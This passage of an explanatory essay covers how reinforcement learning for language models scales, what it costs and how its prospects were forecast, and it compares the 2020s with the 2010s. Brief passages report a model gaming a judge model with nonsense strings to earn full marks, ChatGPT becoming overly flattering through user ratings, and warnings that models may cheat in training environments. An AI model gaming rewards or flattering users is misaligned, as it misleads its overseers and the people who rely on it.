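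Developers can make up for inefficient training by doing more of it, if the gains continue. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues measured this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor, and fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with C GPU-hours of computing, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows, C_mid is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then succeeds in 40% of attempts after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and 57.6% after 16,000.

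Khatri's team found that many popular changes to the training method mainly affected how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling and hardly raised that ceiling. Starting with a bigger model raised it more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a much larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion weights, using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

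They tested each model on 1,000 new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curves describe improvement at a familiar task, not transfer to others. The ceiling is also uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one that gains the same number of points from every tenfold increase in computing and never levels off. Both curves fitted the data almost perfectly and predicted results well for up to twice the computing in mathematics, though less well in programming and planning. A forecast for a hundred times the computing would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

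In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare two uses of extra computing power, training a model for longer and letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it. Ord concluded that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. By Ord's reading of the charts, the scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 on one version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training grew 10,000-fold.

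Such increases were possible because reinforcement learning had started with almost no computing power. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 140,000 GPU-hours. Ten thousand times that would occupy about 160,000 GPUs for a year. Ord expects further gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, so today's expensive reasoning soon becomes cheap. It also thought Ord had very little data. In any case, the exchange rate can't hold everywhere. If it did, a model with almost no reinforcement learning could catch up just by writing 100 times as much. Training also teaches a model to use a long answer productively, so the benefits of training and of longer answers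 depend on each other.

### From five percent to most of the bill

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the two stages for three later models, including Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
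|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours is larger than its share of the computation. In pretraining the text already exists, so a processor can work on thousands of tokens at once and stay busy. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its answers first, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Generating many answers together helps, but some take far longer than others, and an agent may also have to wait for a test to finish or a web page to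 load.

If pretraining used 40% of the processors' capacity and reinforcement learning used 10%, Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would be about 0.4 in arithmetic operations. These percentages are only illustrative. A developer still has to pay for all the GPU-hours, whether or not the processors are busy.

Long attempts also take up a lot of memory, and language models that grade the answers need their own processors. Lambert also cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring models for bad behaviour adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. These shares include experiments and failed runs, so they do not give the ratio for any one model.

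Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, made more than 100 million attempts during its four weeks of reinforcement learning. If each attempt had earned one pass-or-fail reward, the rewards from 100 million attempts would have contained at most 12.5 megabytes of information, about as much as a few photographs.

### Pretraining starts to improve again

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) described most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. His view is close to LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake.

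OpenAI's measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, and lower values are better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. A loss of 0.76 equals 1.1 bits per token, so Ord's estimate of 3 bits is too high for a recent model reading code. At 1.1 bits, pretraining's advantage over learning from a 10,000-token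 attempt would be about 11,000 times instead of 30,000.

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) puts their overall capability scores at 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference includes the benefit of o3's longer answers.

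Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar pattern across companies. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, and since then they have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

From GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's pretraining improved too. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

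The cause is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. In that case, the steep fall would reflect catching up, and the long flat stretch before it would be little evidence of the limits of pretraining. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and it has also changed how it divides text into tokens.

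Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR: models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss can't measure that difference. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss depends only on pretraining, not on the reinforcement learning that follows.

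Better pretraining probably reduces how much reinforcement learning a model needs, but does not remove the need for it. In Khatri's experiments, a stronger starting model reached the same score with far less reinforcement learning.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Another way to reduce the number of attempts a model needs is to learn more from each one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so the good steps in a failed attempt are treated the same as the bad ones. A *critic*, the value model that PPO uses and DeepSeek dropped, can give each part separate credit by estimating how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point. But the critic takes computing power to train, and its estimates can be wrong.

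Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI. They used simulated control tasks, maths problems and agents that work in a computer's command line. In each setting, they varied the *batch size*, which here means the number of attempts the model makes before each update. They also varied how far PPO relied on its critic, using this rule:

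λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

H is the length of an attempt and α is a constant. For an attempt of 200 steps, an α of 0.1 gives a λ of 0.95, so training relies heavily on the critic. An α of 1.5 gives a λ of 0.997, so training relies mostly on the actual result.

PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. In mathematics, at 1,024 attempts per update, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied heavily on its critic, and it matched the other versions. For the command-line agents, PPO led at 128 attempts per update, but GRPO matched it by 2,048.

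Wei and colleagues explain this through noise and bias. Whether one attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, and both a critic and a larger batch reduce the effect of luck. But a critic that consistently misestimates the value of some situations does so in every attempt, so a larger batch does not correct its errors. Once the batch is large enough to remove most of the noise, the critic adds little besides bias.

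Critics are more useful on longer tasks, which are noisier. On Pendulum, when each attempt had 5 steps, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic with only four attempts per update. When each attempt had 200 steps, GRPO needed 65,536 attempts per update to beat it. On HalfCheetah, a version of PPO that relied less on its critic was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

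This helps to explain DeepSeek's choice. Large batches of maths answers are practical when each answer takes a few minutes, and they make a critic less useful. When an attempt takes an hour and a half, a critic is more likely to be worth the extra computation. But the language models in these tests had only 3 or 4 billion weights. Wei's team also ran each command-line experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between those runs.

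### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A third option is to replace the single reward with feedback on every token. Ordinary distillation does this, but the student model learns what to do only in situations its teacher reached, and may fail to recover from its own mistakes.

*On-policy distillation* has the student write the answer and the teacher assess it. For each token, the teacher reports the probability it would have given to the student's choice. The feedback on a token is:

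ln(π_teacher / π_student)

If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the feedback is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the feedback is +0.47. Because every token gets its own feedback, a 10,000-token answer gets 10,000 pieces of feedback instead of one. The teacher only has to process the answer, which is much faster than generating one.

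In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion weights that had already learned from a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU-hours. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0% of the problems before this further training, 90.0% after reinforcement learning and 93.3% after distillation. This agrees with the finding by Yue's team that a teacher can give a model solutions it would otherwise almost never produce.

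The saving depends on already having a better model, and training that model also costs money. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then combine their skills in a single model through on-policy distillation. Lambert says that Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash and that DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models use it too. The method avoids some of the conflict that DeepMind found when it trained one network on several games at once, because each specialist learns only its own subject.

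### Making long tasks cheaper

Agents that use tools have the most to gain from such methods, because their attempts are long and often involve waiting. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists stable, sample-efficient training as one of the main problems in building agents that operate a computer. Golatkar's *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (2026) presents five lessons from Amazon's work on helping agents learn more from each training run.

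One Amazon project, *MURPHY* (Soatto, 2026), concerns programming over several rounds. Standard GRPO treats each answer as a separate attempt and rewards only the final result. *MURPHY* takes account of feedback between rounds and passes credit back to earlier ones, so a first program that fails its tests can still earn some credit if it leads to a second one that passes.

*PivotRL* (2026) avoids repeating whole tasks. It starts with recordings of successful work and lets the model try different actions at individual points in them. It then concentrates on the points where the results differ, because GRPO gets no training signal when every action the model tries leads to the same result.

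Other researchers make each attempt faster and cheaper without reducing the number needed. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on a stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. The time an agent spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The agents did as well on the live web as those that had trained on it, though copying the relevant part of the web is evidently much easier than simulating a robot's hand.

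### Learning within a session

A reasoning model can be extremely inefficient in training and still learn quickly in use, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. During a session, it keeps what it learns in its *context*, the text and other information it can refer to.

A company pays for training once, but the resulting model serves millions of people. Patel estimates that models in training are roughly a millionth as sample-efficient as a person, but acknowledges that this may not matter much if efficiency within a session keeps improving. People often take six months to become useful in a new job. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might never need to change its weights.

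The memory this takes is a serious obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights have only about 0.075 bits of storage for each token it read in training, some 35 million times less. A context of a million tokens would therefore need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Newer designs compress the context, but what the model learned in it is still lost when the context is deleted. Written notes can preserve facts, but Patel doubts they can pass on a skill, any more than one student's notes on playing the saxophone would let the next student play it.

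### Why continual learning needs efficient training

*Continual learning* means updating a model's weights from experience after its release, without losing earlier skills. This would let the model keep what it learns during use without an ever-growing context. But updating the weights this way is as inefficient as other training.

Some products already learn this way, but only from huge numbers of similar examples. The programming tool Cursor has a model that suggests edits and learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. A single accountant's office produces far less data. Its employees might correct the model on some local rule twice, which is enough for a new colleague to learn the rule but far too little for GRPO. The model also can't try the same client meeting 16 times and compare the results.

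The updates can also damage the model. They can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, where learning a new task erases an old one, or *loss of plasticity*, where a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two new kinds of object in photographs. A well-tuned network got up to 89% right on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear classifier. The researchers saw a similar decline when PPO controlled a simulated four-legged robot and the friction of the ground kept changing.

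In the declining networks, many units had stopped responding to their input, and the weights had grown large. Dohare's team prevented the decline by continually resetting a very small share of the least useful units to random values. BBF's partial resets on Atari serve a similar purpose. These networks were tiny compared with language models and started from random weights, so large pretrained models may keep their plasticity for longer. But a model that learned from its users every day for years would face an even longer series of changing tasks.

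*Self-distillation* is one possible way to learn more from a little experience. It works like on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the same model with the whole session in its context. Suppose a model has learned during a week at a company that new code must go to a particular test server first. With that week in its context, it picks the right command 95% of the time, and without it only 5%. Self-distillation trains the model to match, without the context, the probabilities it gives with the context, so that the lesson is stored in its weights. Nobody has to write a reward, and every token provides feedback.

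Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of this in early 2026, with worked demonstrations as the teacher's extra context. Their models learned new tasks better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and forgot much less. But demonstrations are cleaner training material than a record of a week's office work, from which the model has to pick out what is worth learning. If it drew the wrong conclusion, self-distillation would make the mistake permanent. The teacher's feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes an error, because the teacher is then judging an answer it would never have continued. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from that point.

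Patel's more speculative idea is to let a model build its own simulation of a job and practise there overnight, much as EfficientZero practised in its learned model of an Atari game. Most of the practice would then no longer require real customers, though the total amount would not fall. The simulation would have to be accurate enough that what the model learned in it also worked in the real job. Lu's team could not train a new policy to play Pong in most of the world models it tested, and an office is considerably harder to predict than that game.

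## Predictions and investment since 2024, compared with those of the 2010s

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, Aidan McLaughlin argued in *The Problem with Reasoners* that reasoning models like it "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". At school, McLaughlin had wondered how to train an agent to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could be the reward, but then the agent would never surpass the teacher. He thought o1 had a similar problem, because it had practised on questions with known answers, and most of what people care about has no known answer.

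McLaughlin's evidence was limited but fair for its time. An early version of R1 reasoned about a haiku much as an ordinary model did, and got the syllable count wrong in every line. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview did worse at personal writing than the much cheaper GPT-4o. He predicted that if companies built better reasoners but not larger models, AI would stay at GPT-4's level for corporate strategy, philosophy, understanding social trends and giving feedback on essays.

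Nathan Lambert predicted the opposite in January 2025. In Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, he argued that working step by step helps a model manage complexity, so the benefits would spread beyond mathematics and code.

McLaughlin was largely right about reinforcement learning that uses only checkable problems. R1-Zero wrote badly, and the models in Hu's study gained little in law or medicine from practising mathematics. But the damage to writing was easier to repair than he expected, as DeepSeek showed with the finished R1. Some evidence also supports Lambert. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Xiang Yue reports that practice in mathematics improved results on non-reasoning tasks mostly when researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

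Two of McLaughlin's other guesses were poor. He doubted that GPT-4.5 would ever appear, but OpenAI released it three months later. He also feared that teaching a model to think for a million tokens might leave it able to do only mathematics, but GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer and learn unfamiliar games. His main forecast is harder to judge because there is no good test of corporate strategy, and companies later improved both pretraining and reasoning.

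### "RL finally generalizes"

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *The Second Half* (April 2025) that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", because one recipe now worked for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer.

According to Yao, reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and prior knowledge. He says researchers spent decades on the algorithm and almost no time on prior knowledge, which turned out to matter most. He had seen the problem in 2019, when he trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The model took millions of steps to improve at one game, and the skill did not carry over to the next. He thought people do better because they reason before acting. For example, a player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, and that a locked chest may contain one.

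In standard theory, adding thoughts to the list of possible actions should make learning harder. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million. Picking one at random earns $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to almost nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they earn no reward directly. Yao's informal answer was that pretraining has already made the model familiar with many of these boxes, and that opening some of them helps it find the money.

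"Generalizes" can mean that the same training method works on many tasks, or that what a model learns from one task helps with others. Yao had good evidence for generalization in the first sense, but Google Research had said something similar about DQN in 2015. The advance since then is that a single network can do many tasks with the same weights. Models still generalize only partly in the second sense, as the weak transfer from mathematics to law shows.

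Yao also predicted that models would solve new benchmarks faster and faster. ARC-AGI-3 fits this prediction well, since the best models nearly solved it within eight months of its launch.

Yao was more cautious about economic value. By April 2025, AI had beaten most people in exams without visibly changing GDP, which he called the *utility problem*. He blamed the way researchers test models. A benchmark gives a model 500 separate tasks and averages the scores, whereas an engineer at Google handles later tasks better as she learns the company's code. The utility problem has persisted. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not increased.

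### Three doubters in late 2025

Andrej Karpathy objected to the learning rule. He told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning is "terrible", but that the earlier methods were worse. He compared learning from one final score to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the attempt and decide which parts had gone well.

A language model could do that review, but Karpathy thought it would be too easy to fool. In one training run, a model suddenly seemed to have solved mathematics because the judge model gave full marks to answers that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there will always be other strings that fool it.

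Karpathy expected the field to need three to five more major changes to its algorithms, and about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee. He listed computer use and continual learning among the missing abilities. A year later, agents had become much better at using computers, and on-policy distillation had given developers a way to provide feedback on every token. Continual learning had improved much less. One year is too short to judge a ten-year forecast, though agents have improved faster than his tone suggested.

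Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, was more concerned with generalisation. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he told Patel about a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He asked how the same model could do so well on difficult tests.

Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career. He suspected that developers made the problem worse by choosing training environments that resembled the tests they wanted to do well on.

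People may learn to drive quickly because evolution has given them excellent vision. Sutskever pointed out that the same explanation can't work for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those subjects from much less practice than models need, they probably have a better way of learning. He thought a machine that learned as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out".

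They had not petered out by December 2026. The mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results came in the year after the interview. But Sutskever gave no date, and he said companies might earn enormous revenue even after progress stalled, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He also expected value functions to become useful again, and the experiments by Wei's team suggest that they may be, at least for long tasks.

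In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel based an argument against the companies on their spending to train models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, general intelligence is not close.

Patel's example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification was easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task will be something else. An employee is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

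The argument about spending is weaker than the one about slides. A company that doesn't know when continual learning will arrive can sensibly train useful skills in the meantime, even if it expects the breakthrough soon. Patel accepted that training common skills once for everyone makes sense, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one workplace.

Patel made three forecasts that people can check.

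- **In 2026**, companies would probably release something they called continual learning, but matching people would take another 5 to 10 years. In June 2026 Patel was still calling learning on the job the next big breakthrough.
- **By 2030**, AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI alone was earning about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, so this could happen early.
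- **Also by 2030**, AI would still not have automated all knowledge work. Patel noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even compared with $10 trillion, OpenAI's revenue is only 0.5%.

Some people who built the reasoning models share part of this concern. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3, left OpenAI to work on it. He says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that when a model fails at a task, it has no good way to update what it knows.

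### Experience instead of human text

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton agree that systems should learn continually, but they think the main obstacle is dependence on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argued that the most useful human text would soon run out, and that a system can't find new theorems or technologies by imitating what people already know. They imagined an agent trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago, which would have explained physics in religious terms and would have had to run experiments to get any further.

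Their example of a better approach was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more, using a program that checked each step.

Silver and Sutton admitted that earlier reinforcement learning had not moved from simulators to open-ended problems. They expected future agents to succeed by learning over months or years from *grounded* rewards, which measure the effects of an action instead of a person's opinion of it beforehand. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from someone who tasted the cake, rather than from an expert who judged the recipe. A fitness assistant might get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A separate network would choose how to combine these measurements and adjust that choice over time according to the user's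 satisfaction.

This would reduce the need for human experts, but not for experience. It would also run into Patel's repeatability problem, since a user can't relive the same month several times with different advice. Grounded rewards can also be bad. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", which resemble the user ratings that probably helped make ChatGPT overly flattering that same month.

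Karpathy doubted the comparison with animals that often accompanies this view, because a zebra can run within minutes of birth and so doesn't learn to run from scratch. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to supply what animals inherit.

The results of 2026 support only part of Silver and Sutton's case. AI systems proved theorems that appeared in no human text, and a program that checks proofs provides the kind of reward Silver and Sutton wanted. But those systems started from models trained on huge amounts of text. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve faster in 2026, although Silver and Sutton had described progress from human data as slowing. Some of that improvement may have come from text written by other models. So far, learning from experience has worked best when added to training on human text.

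### The companies built on this idea

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning. The company will train them on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

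Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Ineffable Intelligence hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Its September recruits included Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on AlphaStar, and Lasse Espeholt, who led the work on IMPALA. The deeper network in the CoinRun experiments came from IMPALA. Constantin (2026) observes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six "cofounders" had founded the company.

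Investors backed Ineffable on the basis of Silver's record and an idea, before there was a system to test. They valued the company at many times what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. If Ineffable relies on self-play, it will have to address Sutskever's objection that agents competing with each other mainly learn skills such as negotiation and strategy.

Sutton's own venture, Oak Lab, started in July 2026. Its name recalls OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design Sutton presented in 2025. An OaK agent picks out features of its experience and sets itself the task of reaching each one. It then learns models of what happens when it reaches them, and uses these models to plan. For example, a robot that noticed doorways could practise reaching them and later plan a route from door to door instead of step by step.

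OaK would not need people to supply every task, but it would need a network that can keep learning for years without getting worse at learning. Sutton acknowledged that nobody could yet build one reliably, and his work with Dohare had shown how ordinary networks lose this ability. OaK was only a design when he presented it, so it provides no evidence yet about whether experience can replace human text.

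### A market for places to practise

The larger AI companies have invested in environments where language models can practise. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (September 2025) cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Actual spending may have differed.

Start-ups and established data companies competed for this work. The start-up Mechanize offered engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments. One founder compared the job to making a very boring video game. Ross Taylor, who had worked on AI at Meta, warned that even the best public environments usually needed serious changes before use, and that models might learn to cheat in them.

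Patel takes this market as a sign that models generalise poorly, since a good learner would not need a practice version of every program. A more hopeful interpretation is that a company buying thousands of different environments may be repeating the CoinRun experiments on a larger scale. In those experiments, agents generalised well only after training on thousands of levels. This approach would work best if the environments covered the variety of real work. If they mostly resemble benchmarks, as Sutskever suspects, benchmark scores will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

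### How the two periods compare

| | 2013 to 2019 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Few outside the developers' own companies | Many people and businesses |
| What one trained network can do | Usually one game or one physical skill | Mathematics, programming, writing, computer use and unfamiliar games |
| Where it practises | Games and physics simulators | Problems with known answers, software tests and copies of websites |
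| Who loses money if progress slows | Mainly Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI's donors | Those companies, other private investors and public shareholders |

The clearest difference is in revenue. DeepMind's 2018 income of about £103 million came from other parts of Alphabet, and it lost £470 million that year. The next year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. OpenAI has far more outside customers but still loses money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

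Revenue is weaker evidence of reinforcement learning's value than it looks. ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Customers pay for a product that also depends on pretraining, and no public figures show how much less they would pay without reinforcement learning.

The range of tasks is better evidence, because it directly concerns the old weakness. Dependence on simulators has changed less. Language models can practise on real mathematics and programming problems, but for most other work somebody still has to build an environment and decide how to score performance.

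The potential losses are now much larger and affect more people. Alphabet could pay for DeepMind out of its advertising profits, whereas Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026. It was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Shareholders who paid that price were counting on years of further growth. If progress slowed, many could lose money even if the existing products kept selling.

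The comparison is also misleading about the 2010s. Reinforcement learning on games did not lead to general intelligence, but many of its funders did very well. Google acquired DeepMind, which later built AlphaFold. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion by October 2025 because of OpenAI's language models, a separate line of research from its work on games. Investors in the 2020s could likewise make money despite being wrong about reinforcement learning, and those who are right about it may still have paid too much.
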